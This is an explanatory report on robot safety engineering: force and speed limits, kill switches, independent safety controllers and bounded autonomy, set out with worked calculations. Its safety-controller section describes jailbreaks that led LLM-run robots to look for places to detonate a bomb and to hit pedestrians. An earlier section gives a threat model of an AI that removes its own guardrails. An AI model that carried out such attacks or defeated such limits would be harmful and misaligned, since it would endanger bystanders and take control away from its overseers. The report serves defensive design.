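# Building safety limits, kill switches and bounded autonomy into robots before general AI

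## How a robot is controlled, and what the proposal asks

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of a computer. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote each robot's software for one job, such as welding a seam or climbing stairs. Since late 2023, companies have been using large AI models, closely related to those behind chatbots, to control robots that walk, lift and carry things among people.

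The software on such a robot can change overnight, but the motors, gears and wiring stay for the life of the machine. So if someone eventually runs a general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual tasks a person can do) on robots on sale now, the limits on those robots will mostly be the ones their builders put in beforehand. These could include caps on force and speed, a kill switch (any means of disabling a robot against the wishes of whoever or whatever controls it) and bounded autonomy, which restricts where, when and on what tasks the robot may act without a person's approval. Whether any of these limits would hold depends first on where in the machine they are located.

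### From an instruction to a moving joint

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a humanoid robot to put a box on a shelf. The robot weighs 70 kg, walks at 1 m/s, moves its hands at up to 1.5 m/s and has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. The robot and its figures are invented, and later calculations reuse them.

The worker's words go to the AI model, which also receives camera images and the current joint angles. *Introducing Helix 02*, an unusually full account of how such a model works from the humanoid maker Figure, describes three neural networks, one above the other. The top network works slowly, interpreting the scene and the language and selecting a step such as carrying bowls to a counter. The middle network uses that step, along with images, touch and joint readings, to set target angles for every joint in the body 200 times a second. The bottom network keeps the robot balanced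 while it follows those targets, and sends commands to the actuators (the motors and their gearing) 1,000 times a second.

A target angle is not yet a force. On many robots a small controller at each motor does the conversion, and *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives the usual rule:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

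The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that keeps it from overshooting. Suppose the spring constant Kp at the robot's elbow is 100 newton-metres per radian (again an invented figure). If the elbow is at rest and 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, short of its target, the rule gives a torque of 20 newton-metres. The motor drive then sends the matching current through the motor's windings, the forearm moves, and a sensor measures the new angle for the next round.

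| Layer | What it does | Typical rate per second | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Turns words and images into goals, then into target angles | A few for goals, 50 to 200 for targets | Learned |
| Motion controller | Balances the body and coordinates the joints | About 1,000 | Once a hand-written program, increasingly learned |
| Motor drive | Turns targets into torque and current | 1,000 to 8,000 | Fixed program |
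| Joint | Moves the limb | Continuous | Physics: windings, gears, weight, friction |

Learned layers are replacing programmed ones at lower levels of the control system. In *Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for walking humanoids, a learned policy sends joint targets 50 times a second to the controller built into each motor. Figure reports that its balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, so its performance claims need some caution. The change in architecture matters more here than the robot's performance, because any speed limit written into the replaced code would have been lost unless somebody rebuilt it elsewhere.

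Lower layers also run faster. A policy that issues 50 commands a second leaves 20 milliseconds between them, and in that time the warehouse robot's hand can travel 3 cm. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that balances and jumps. Its policy runs at the same rate, but its joint controllers run 8,000 times a second, making 160 corrections for every command from the policy. A limit in a lower layer can therefore act long before the policy's next command arrives.

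*Tune to Learn* (2026) gives a small working example. A learned policy steers a robot arm 50 times a second. Beneath it, a fixed loop computes the torques 1,000 times a second and clamps them to a set maximum before sending them to the robot. If the warehouse robot's elbow had such a clamp, set at 40 newton-metres, and the AI wrongly set a target one radian away, the spring rule would give 100 newton-metres and the clamp would let 40 through. The clamp would do this under any AI, because it only compares the computed torque with the maximum.

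The lower layers lack information about the robot's surroundings. A motor drive has only readings of angle, speed and current, so it applies the same 40 newton-metres whether the robot's forearm meets a carton or a person's wrist. Much of robot safety engineering consists of getting a few facts, such as whether a person is within reach, down to a device simple enough to trust.

### Robot foundation models

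The AI at the top of the chain is now often a robot foundation model, a large model trained to turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements across many tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on these and related models. It contrasts them with earlier robot learning, in which researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment on far smaller datasets.

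Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text on the web, so it already links the word "shelf" to pictures of shelves. The model writes text in units called tokens, and one popular method reassigns the least-used tokens to movements, as the Physical AI Safety Institute explains in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026). People then steer a robot by remote control through many tasks, and training adjusts the model until it produces the same movements when given the same images and instructions. Many newer models replace these tokens with a separate component that generates a short run of smooth future movements. Training datasets have grown quickly. RT-1, a forerunner from 2022, learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots of a single type, whereas π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of remote-controlled work on several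 types.

An engineer can write down nearly everything a single-task robot will do and check each movement, but no such list exists for a robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction. Testing only partly makes up for this. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical success rates in controlled benchmarks at around 80 to 90 per cent, and Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

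The model may run on the robot, on a remote server, or both. Google's Gemini Robotics keeps its large vision-language part in the cloud and a smaller part, which produces the movements, on the robot. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Kadam and Parsa, and a newer group with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. The Physical AI Safety Institute sees strong incentives to move the computing on board, because delays and dropped connections are a serious problem for a moving robot. It also expects onboard models to be harder to secure against hacking and misuse. An operator can cut off a remote AI by disconnecting the robot from the network, provided the robot then stops safely, but an onboard AI keeps running after the connection is cut.

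### Limits beneath the AI

The proposal puts the limits in the layers beneath the AI model, so that they still apply if the AI is replaced. Builders would limit the body's strength, speed and reach, and add a safety controller, a separate, simple computer that can slow or stop the robot whatever the AI commands. They would design the stop to leave the robot in a safe state, where it harms no one, for instance kneeling with its motors unpowered. They would also set which decisions need a person's approval, and protect all of these measures against removal. Commands pass down through the layers, and each layer can reduce or block a command from above, but no layer can loosen a limit set below it. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) likewise advise designing robots for safety from the beginning, because one software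 update may be enough for millions of them to be misused.

People already swap the AI that controls a robot without changing the robot's body, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a contest where a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does household chores. The team trained one robot foundation model for all 100 tasks. For 14 of these, they also had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the same robot through software tools for looking and moving, after a practice session. Astra scored 0.639 on average and the trained robot model 0.108, where the score measures the share of a task's goals achieved. The comparison favors Astra because the team picked tasks on which it had already done better in their own trials. Still, a model that nobody built for that robot did useful work with the same arms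 and range of motion.

A serious objection to relying on low-level limits alone is that many harmful acts take very little force. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes a firefighting humanoid at a Beijing fair in August 2026 that shut a gas valve and cut the power without a remote control. Opening a gas valve takes much the same hand movement at much the same speed, so no torque clamp could block one and allow the other. The proposal therefore includes bounded autonomy as well as limits on the body. The limits on decisions are probably harder to build, because they depend on what an action means, which the simple devices at the bottom of the chain cannot detect.

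### Four cases of rising difficulty

What a limit must withstand depends on what has gone wrong. Four cases cover most of the ground.

1. A fault. A sensor breaks, a wire works loose or a program crashes. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and fit a spare.
2. An AI that errs. Every part works and the command is wrong. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The AI is not aiming at a gap in the limits, though it may stumble into one.
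3. A robot misused or hijacked by people. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which attackers talked AI-driven robots out of their safety rules, a technique known as jailbreaking. A hijacker may also have the robot on a workbench with its covers off, and unlike a fault, a hijacker goes looking for the weak spot.
4. An AI that works against the limits. It would search as a hijacker does, from inside the machine, and possibly on every robot that runs the same model. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, warn that a physical body may make an AI much harder to shut off, and that systems with access to their own hardware may remove guardrails.

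A safety measure that is enough in one case can be useless in another. For example, a second distance sensor protects well if the first fails, but it doesn't help if someone unplugs both.

### Robots and their AI in late 2026

Chinese factories made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an industry ministry official expected over 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper. Another ministry official gave the same forecast in July in Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). A Chinese industry committee, whose report Global Times covered in August, put the country's share of world shipments at 97 per cent, which would mean that all other countries together shipped only about 1,200 robots in the first half.

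All these numbers come from Chinese officials or Chinese industry, and robots that have shipped may not be in use yet. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that many humanoids remain limited-purpose machines that can do little more than sit at a reception desk. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a government programme of June 2026 aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units. That is a tenth of the expected output.

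Investors are betting on much more. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts over $18.7 billion raised by mid-2026, about $7.9 billion of it by companies that concentrate on robot models and the rest by humanoid makers. One humanoid maker, Figure, had raised $1.9 billion. The institute knows of almost no funding dedicated to the safety of these models, though it raises money for that work itself. Its estimate is best read as covering only research on the models, since ordinary machine-safety engineering inside the companies would hardly show up in such a count.

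General-purpose AI is getting better at operating robots that other people built. In *Project Fetch* (November 2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed, and its largest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and reading the robot's sensors. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

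One accident that day fits the case of error, though people made the error. The Claude team told its robot to go forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, and the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. A distance sensor wired to a stop could have halted the robot without anyone having to grab it.

Two teams on one day are thin evidence about how much AI helps people. In a follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher only to plug in the laptop, enter the first prompt and approve the model's steps. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not push the ball home precisely, and the tasks did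 not involve low-level control of the joints. The model worked through the layers the manufacturer supplied, which is where the proposal would put the limits.

Drones show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the testing company Andon Labs split the task of finding and following a person through an office into five sub-tasks and tried 15 models on them. On four of the five, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a baseline set by people working with AI. It failed to map the office, and when flying the real drone, it hit a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

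Cost still limits the use of robots. According to Anthropic's index of US job tasks, robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but they compete on cost for just 0.3 per cent.

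## Limiting strength, speed, reach and onboard computing

The joint is the lowest layer of a robot and the only one that runs no program. A limit built into the joint holds whatever AI controls the robot, because no command can make a motor deliver more than its windings and battery allow. The elbow torque clamp in the earlier example is also low in the chain, but it is code, so anyone who can load new code onto the robot can raise or delete it.

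### Limits that need no software

An electric motor's torque rises with the current through it, up to a peak that depends on the battery, the wiring and the magnets. Its speed is also limited, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, and it stops accelerating once the two voltages nearly match.

A gearbox trades speed for strength. If the motor in the warehouse robot's elbow can produce 0.5 newton-metres and spin at 300 radians per second, an 80:1 gearbox turns that into 40 newton-metres at 3.75 radians per second, ignoring friction. With 0.4 metres from elbow to hand, the hand can push with 100 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 10 kg, and move at 1.5 m/s. Halving the gear ratio halves the force to 50 N but doubles the speed to 3 m/s, whereas using a smaller motor can reduce both force and speed.

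A strength or speed limit that needs no software has to be based on the motor's peak torque and speed, since an AI in control of the drive could reach them. The torque on a data sheet is often what the motor can sustain without overheating, and many motors can give two or three times as much for a few seconds. Some drives can also push a motor past its normal top speed by weakening its magnetic field.

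A slipping clutch cuts off torque more sharply. A spring presses two plates together, and they slide once the torque exceeds what friction can hold. A clutch in the elbow set to 40 newton-metres limits torque as the clamp in code does, but changing the limit takes a spanner. In a collision, the clutch also reduces how much of the spinning motor's momentum reaches whatever the arm hits. A clutch in the knee would have a drawback, because the robot falls if its leg slips under load. A metal block can similarly limit range of motion by stopping a joint from turning past it.

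These parts work the same way whatever the source of a bad command, but they protect much less against someone who has tools and has removed the covers.

### How fast a robot may bump into someone

The most widely used limits on a robot's strength and speed come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification that ISO, the international standards body, published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Its contents are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The specification permits only contact that causes neither pain nor injury, as the trade association A3 explains in *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*.

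*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind the speed limit. The specification treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring of stiffness k. Pressing that spring until it pushes back with a force F stores F²/2k joules of energy. The specification then assumes the worst about the collision, namely that all the energy of the relative motion, ½μv², goes into the person. Setting the two energies equal gives

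maximum speed = F / √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

Here μ is the reduced mass of the pair, which is always less than the lighter of the two masses. The formula uses the robot's effective mass, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. When a robot's hand taps someone, the effective mass is less than the mass of the whole machine. According to *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), the specification lets builders estimate it as half the mass of the robot's moving parts, plus the mass of whatever the robot is carrying.

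*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the specification's values for the chest as a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies when the robot traps the person. It doubles for a brief bump, from which the person can recoil. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives this doubling for the back of the hand, with 280 N allowed in the first half-second and 140 N after that. Applying the same factor to the chest gives 280 N.

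With an effective robot mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the maximum speed is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or 0.63 m/s. The table repeats the calculation for other contacts with the chest. Its last row treats the person as immovable, so μ is the robot's effective mass.

| Contact with the chest | Effective robot mass | Force limit | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light arm, person free to move | 1.4 kg | 280 N | 1.5 m/s |
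| Heavier arm, or an arm with a load | 10 kg | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Whole warehouse robot, at half its mass | 35 kg | 280 N | 0.41 m/s |
| Whole warehouse robot, at its full mass | 70 kg | 280 N | 0.35 m/s |
| Whole robot at half its mass, person against a wall | 35 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

The warehouse robot fails on both counts. It walks at 1 m/s, and at that speed the formula predicts a force of about 680 N even if only half its mass is included. Halving the mass is a rule of thumb for robot arms, and a stiff robot walking into someone may hit with more than half its mass. Its hands move at 1.5 m/s, which is acceptable only if the effective mass of the arm, including anything in the hand, stays under about 1.4 kg.

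Making an arm lighter also appears to raise the permitted speed more than making the whole robot lighter. Cutting an arm from 10 kg to 1.4 kg more than doubles the permitted speed, whereas cutting the whole robot's effective mass from 70 kg to 35 kg adds only 0.06 m/s. Even an infinitely heavy robot could bump a 40 kg person at 0.28 m/s if the person is free to move, because the impact pushes them aside. If the person is trapped, each added kilogram lowers the permitted speed further. *3D Collision-Force-Map* calculates that an industrial arm with about 30 kg of moving parts would have to stay under 0.13 m/s to be safe for a clamped hand.

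Padding also raises the speed limit. With a cover as springy as the chest, the combined stiffness halves and the limit for a 10 kg arm rises from 0.63 to 0.89 m/s. The cover has to be thick enough to compress by 11 mm under a force of 280 N.

The shape of the contact matters as much as the speed. A report by the German accident insurers' association, DGUV (2019), says the permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit. Small contacts therefore have to meet a pressure limit. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates a maximum speed of 0.50 m/s for a robot with an effective mass of about 12 kg, given a 1 cm² chest contact and a pressure limit of 240 N/cm².

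The formula relies on a crude model that treats each body part as a single spring, as *3D Collision-Force-Map* points out. ISO expected the values to change in later editions and wrote the specification only for industrial robots, though it noted that the principles may be useful elsewhere. The formula is best treated as a design target. A builder can use it to work out how light and slow a machine must be for a bump not to hurt, then choose motors that cannot exceed that speed.

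### Legs, wheels and falling over

A falling robot can hurt someone without any motor power. At the 280 N limit, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules (280² divided by 2 × 25,000). The warehouse robot, with 70 kg and a centre of mass 0.9 m up, releases about 620 joules if it falls over, nearly 400 times as much.

That ratio overstates the danger in some ways. The 1.6 joules is energy that reaches a person, at a level meant to avoid pain, while the 620 joules is all the energy the fall releases. Most of it may go into the floor and the robot's own frame, and the centre of mass comes to rest some way above the ground. But if even 1 per cent reached someone's chest, it would be about four times the limit. The ratio also leaves out the force on a person trapped under the robot. The robot weighs about 690 N, so the person's chest could be bearing nearly five times the 140 N allowed for a trapped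 body part.

According to a Mint report from the Automate trade show, some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, warned in the report that one "can fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers told the reporter that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. An ISO panel is working on a standard for robots that can lose their balance and expects to publish it by mid-2028.

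Some builders use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics, and its co-founder told Mint that the result "will not fall". A rough calculation shows how much a low centre of mass helps. Suppose the warehouse robot stands with its motors locked and its centre of mass 12 cm behind its toes. Tipping it forward takes about 5 joules, a light shove. If the same 70 kg sits on a wheeled base, with the centre of mass 0.3 m up and 0.3 m from the edge, tipping it takes about 85 joules. The co-founder's claim is still too strong for a machine with long arms, because holding a heavy box far out moves the centre of mass towards the edge. The wheeled robot also can't climb stairs, which makes it less useful to the buyer but keeps it on one floor if it is hijacked.

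Neura Robotics has kept the legs on its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid. If a knee stops responding and the robot cannot recover its balance, the founder says, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This releases as much energy as toppling over, but straight down, where a bystander is less likely to be. Unlike a low centre of mass, a controlled collapse depends on working software and at least some working joints. Cutting the power can cause a fall, so the design of the stop has to account for falling.

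### Building in only what the job needs

The limits described so far address accidents. A hijacker or a hostile AI could exploit anything else the robot can do, so Vermeer and colleagues borrow the rule of least functionality from cybersecurity. Under this rule, designers include only the hardware and software that the intended use requires, and they must justify any further capability. The researchers want regulators to eventually require that justification. As an example, the researchers say a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

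Suppose the warehouse robot only has to move boxes of up to 15 kg between shelves on a flat floor. It can run on wheels and have a pair of wide padded grippers instead of fingered hands. The choice of gripper matters more than grip strength, because a paddle that holds a carton well is useless for handling a key, a lighter or a knife. The arms need to reach only as far as the top shelf. For robots that care for elderly people, Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting grip strength and range of motion so that the robot cannot pinch someone while lifting them.

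The battery limits how long a robot can act without help. If this robot draws 500 watts on average and its battery holds one kilowatt-hour, it can run for two hours and walk about 7 km. This limit holds only if a person has to connect the charger, because a robot that can plug itself in or swap batteries with another robot can keep going.

Vermeer and colleagues advise against adding sensors that a robot's task does not need. A robot without microphones or sharp cameras would be little use for spying, but it still needs sensors to avoid people. It could use a simple distance sensor for stopping and a separate camera with only enough resolution to find a box.

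Vermeer and colleagues think the worst combination in a robot is mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer able to run a general intelligence. They suggest giving a robot only the processing power its functions require, because a machine that cannot hold a large general model is probably less useful to an adversary who has such a model. Their example policies also include a ban on AGI in robot controllers. A memory cap would partly enforce that ban in hardware.

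A cap on a robot's onboard memory limits the size of the model it can run. At two bytes per parameter, a robot foundation model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so a computer sized for the first could not hold the second. But developers can compress models to half a byte per parameter, often with modest losses, which fits 28 billion parameters into the same 14 gigabytes. Nobody knows how many parameters a general intelligence would need, and the number could fall over the life of the robot, so developers can only guess whether a given memory cap would rule one out.

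A cap on onboard computing does not stop an AI from steering the robot from a data centre, and may even encourage builders to use that arrangement. The cap works best on a robot that people can disconnect, because the robot's own computer is too small to run a large model that had been controlling it remotely. The industry's reasons for computing on board conflict with such a cap.

Least functionality is generally hard to apply to humanoids, because the rule assumes a known job and humanoids are sold as machines whose job doesn't have to be specified in advance. If the intended use is "whatever a person might do", legs, fingers and a powerful computer are easy to justify. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want to steer design towards specialised machines, though they concede that few if any of the restrictions come without an economic cost.

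### What a weak robot can still do

Roberta Nelson Shea, a specialist in robot safety standards at the robot maker Universal Robots, raised the main objection when she asked whether a "wimpy" robot handling a knife is an acceptable use, as quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. A knife tip of one square millimetre reaches the pressure limit of 240 N/cm² at 2.4 N, about the weight of a cup of water, and any useful arm can exert more force than that. The contact limits hold only for the surfaces the builder tested, and a robot's contact surface can change whenever it picks something up.

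Sharp tools are not the only danger. As with the gas valve, the most harmful things a robot could do use energy that is already there, such as in a parked lorry or a shelf of solvents. Restricting the gripper's shape and where the wheels can go offers some protection against this, but limiting motor size offers almost none.

Limits on individual robots are also less effective when many robots act together. Ten robots that can each push with 100 N can together push with 1,000 N if they can all reach the same object. More importantly, the catastrophes that Vermeer and colleagues describe depend on coordination across very many machines. For example, vehicles could block the roads to a port, which doesn't require speed or strength, while drones carry explosives to its fuel tanks.

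Weak bodies are still useful, though they offer less protection than the phrase "physically safe robot" suggests. They protect well against the accidents and errors that make up most of the present risk, and they largely prevent a single robot without a tool from directly assaulting someone.

### What makers give up, and what one lawsuit alleges

Customers also pay for strength. To hold a 15 kg box, a robot has to push upwards with 147 N, which is more than the 140 N allowed on a trapped person's chest. A specialised machine can avoid this problem by combining a strong vertical lift with weak horizontal arms. A humanoid uses the same shoulder and elbow to lift and to push horizontally, so an arm that can lift the box can usually also crush someone against the shelf.

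According to IBF Solutions, the revised standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, has a new Class 1 with lighter requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, though it expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall outside this class. Some companies have moved toward weaker robots. Cobot, which makes wheeled robots with arms for hospitals and factories, limits them to walking speed and a modest grip, and its founder told Mint that they have no need to "impart a lot of energy into this space". Walking speed is well above the 0.35 to 0.41 m/s in the table, so Cobot's robots would be gentler than most but may not meet the contact limit by design alone. Noble Machines takes the opposite approach with a two-legged robot for mines and construction sites. It argues that the greatest safety feature is keeping people away from toxic chemicals and heavy machinery, which seems right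 where nobody else is present.

A lawsuit against Figure concerns a strong robot meant for people's homes. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports his allegation that the F.02 humanoid, in impact tests, produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post with more detail from the complaint, puts the force at over 20 times the human pain threshold and adds the claim that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

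The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that gashed a steel refrigerator door. Press accounts differ on whether the gash was a quarter or three-quarters of an inch deep, which is a reason to treat the other numbers with caution. Figure rejects the claims. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Kalil notes that Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025. The company had not filed a response in court when Kalil wrote, and none of these accounts reports a ruling or a settlement.

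If the alleged figure of 20 times the pain threshold were right, slowing the robot down would be a poor remedy. Force rises in proportion to speed in the contact formula, so a hand moving at 1.5 m/s would have to slow to 7.5 cm/s. Reducing the mass would be no easier, because force rises only with the square root of the mass term μ, which would have to shrink 400-fold. A company that discovered this late would have to redesign the arm or keep people away from it. Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory already work inside a Plexiglas cage.

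A less drastic compromise is to let the robot move fast when it is alone and slow down when someone comes near. *Safe physical HRI* describes an arm that slows to 0.42 m/s before a person comes within reach. According to the paper's calculations, the arm must start slowing when the person is 0.73 m away. The warehouse robot could do the same, walking at 1 m/s in an empty aisle and 0.35 m/s in an occupied one, and would lose little time. But a motor or clutch can't detect whether an aisle is occupied, so enforcing this limit requires a sensor and a computer.

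## Placing an independent safety controller beneath the AI

The warehouse robot needs a computer to detect people and set its speed to 1 m/s in an empty aisle and 0.35 m/s in an occupied one. The AI model could do this because it already has access to the cameras, and its developers may have trained it to refuse harmful requests. But researchers have repeatedly got around such refusals, and the training is lost if somebody installs a different model.

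### Why refusals are not enough

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first automated attack on robots run by language models. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that within days the attack worked every time on all three systems the team tried: a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics and a self-driving simulator. It could make the robot dog look for places to detonate a bomb and make the driving system hit pedestrians. Keeping the software secret didn't help much, because the attack worked on the robot dog even though the team could only exchange messages with it, just as it worked on the simulator, whose full code they had.

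Those systems ran on the language models of 2024, and current models may refuse more often. Still, Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes tests in which robots rejected openly violent commands but carried out hazardous ones after the researchers reworded them. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model in another study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model refused 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

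Better refusals would not be enough, because the danger often depends on the robot's surroundings rather than on the request. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper that Barez co-authored, calls for layered guardrails that take account of context. A University of Pennsylvania summary, GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), lists the paper's three lines of defence: explicit written rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

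Two of those three work by improving the AI, so they would have to be rebuilt for every new model. Writing on his own, Barez puts more weight on layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Both need a computer that the AI does not control.

### How the controller cuts the power

In the warehouse robot, distance sensors and joint-speed sensors could send their readings straight to the safety controller, bypassing the AI's computer. The controller would have two small processors, called channels, each with its own sensors. Every few milliseconds, each channel would calculate how fast the hands are moving and how close the nearest object is, then check both numbers against fixed limits. The two channels would also compare results. The controller would stop the robot if either channel detected a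 broken limit or if their results differed by more than a small tolerance.

A crashed program can't report that it has crashed, so the controller also has a watchdog timer. This is a separate circuit that counts down from, say, 10 milliseconds, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and triggers the stop.

The last step is a circuit that removes the torque. A motor drive turns its motor by switching transistors on and off in sequence, thousands of times a second, and each transistor needs a small control voltage to switch on. In a function called safe torque off, that voltage passes through two lines, and each channel holds one of them on. If either line loses voltage, the transistors stay off, the current in the windings dies away and the motor produces no torque. The AI can keep issuing commands and the drive can keep calculating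 currents, but no current reaches the windings. Because the robot moves only while both lines are live, a cut wire or a dead battery in the controller also stops it.

This two-channel arrangement handles faults well. Engineers grade how well in performance levels, which depend on the parts and on how thoroughly the channels check each other. But two channels won't catch a mistake they share. If both run the same program and somebody typed 0.1 m where the limit should be 1 m, both will apply the wrong limit and the cross-check won't detect it, so some builders use two different processors with separately written programs.

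The connection between the AI's computer and the safety controller matters most if the AI is hostile. The AI's computer can safely request that the robot slow down or stop. If it can also request a higher limit or load new code onto the controller, the controller is no longer independent.

Removing torque is also crude, because an arm drops its load and a walking robot falls, releasing the 620 joules worked out earlier. So it makes sense to try a gentler response first and remove torque only if that fails.

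### Handing over to a simpler controller

One gentler response is to give control to a different program. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arrangement called Simplex, which aerospace engineers now usually call run-time assurance. It combines a complex controller that does the job well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified and that only has to keep the machine safe, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the machine until it nears the edge of the region from which the simple controller can still recover, and then the switch hands control to the simple one.

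Suppose the warehouse robot walks towards the edge of a loading dock at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, slowing evenly, so it covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.2 m while braking. The switch has to act at least 0.3 m from the edge. At 2 m/s, with the same braking force, the distance would be 1 m, because the reaction distance doubles to 0.2 m and the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, quadruples to 0.8 m. The calculation uses only the robot's position, speed and brakes, so it applies to any kind of AI.

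In 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School fitted a system with the same purpose to an experimental jet, the X-62A. According to Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025), the system automatically kept pilots within set geographic boundaries, below an altitude ceiling and under a G-force limit. The article gives no failure rates, and its author runs 3Laws, the company that supplied the system.

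It is harder to find a simple controller that can take over a humanoid. A wheeled robot can brake, and an arm bolted to a table can hold still, but a humanoid in mid-stride has to keep balancing. In some recent robots, the program that balances is a neural network. If the fallback depends on that network, nobody has verified the fallback either. A wheeled base gives Simplex a simple fallback, which is a better reason to choose wheels than the low centre of mass alone.

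### How far away a person has to be

For people, the boundary moves. ISO's specification for robots that share a workspace with people lets a robot keep a minimum distance from them instead of limiting how hard it can bump into them. The distance has to cover everything that happens between a person coming too close and the robot standing still:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + ½ × robot's speed × stopping time + margins

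Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the warehouse robot's hand is moving towards the person at 1.5 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 0.80 m, and the hand covers 0.15 m before the robot reacts and 0.30 m while it stops. Adding 0.20 m of margins gives a required separation of 1.45 m. If the robot is also walking forward, so that the hand approaches at 2.5 m/s, the required separation rises to 1.75 m. The margins cover sensor errors and parts of the body that reach ahead of the torso, and 0.20 m is a small allowance because an outstretched arm is longer than that.

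More than half of the 1.45 m comes from the person's own movement, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect. Reacting faster reduces both the distance the person moves and the distance the robot moves. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) timed π0.5, a successor to the robot foundation model π0, at 343 milliseconds per call on a laptop-class processor. If the warehouse robot's AI took that long to detect a person, the 1.45 m would grow to 2.2 m.

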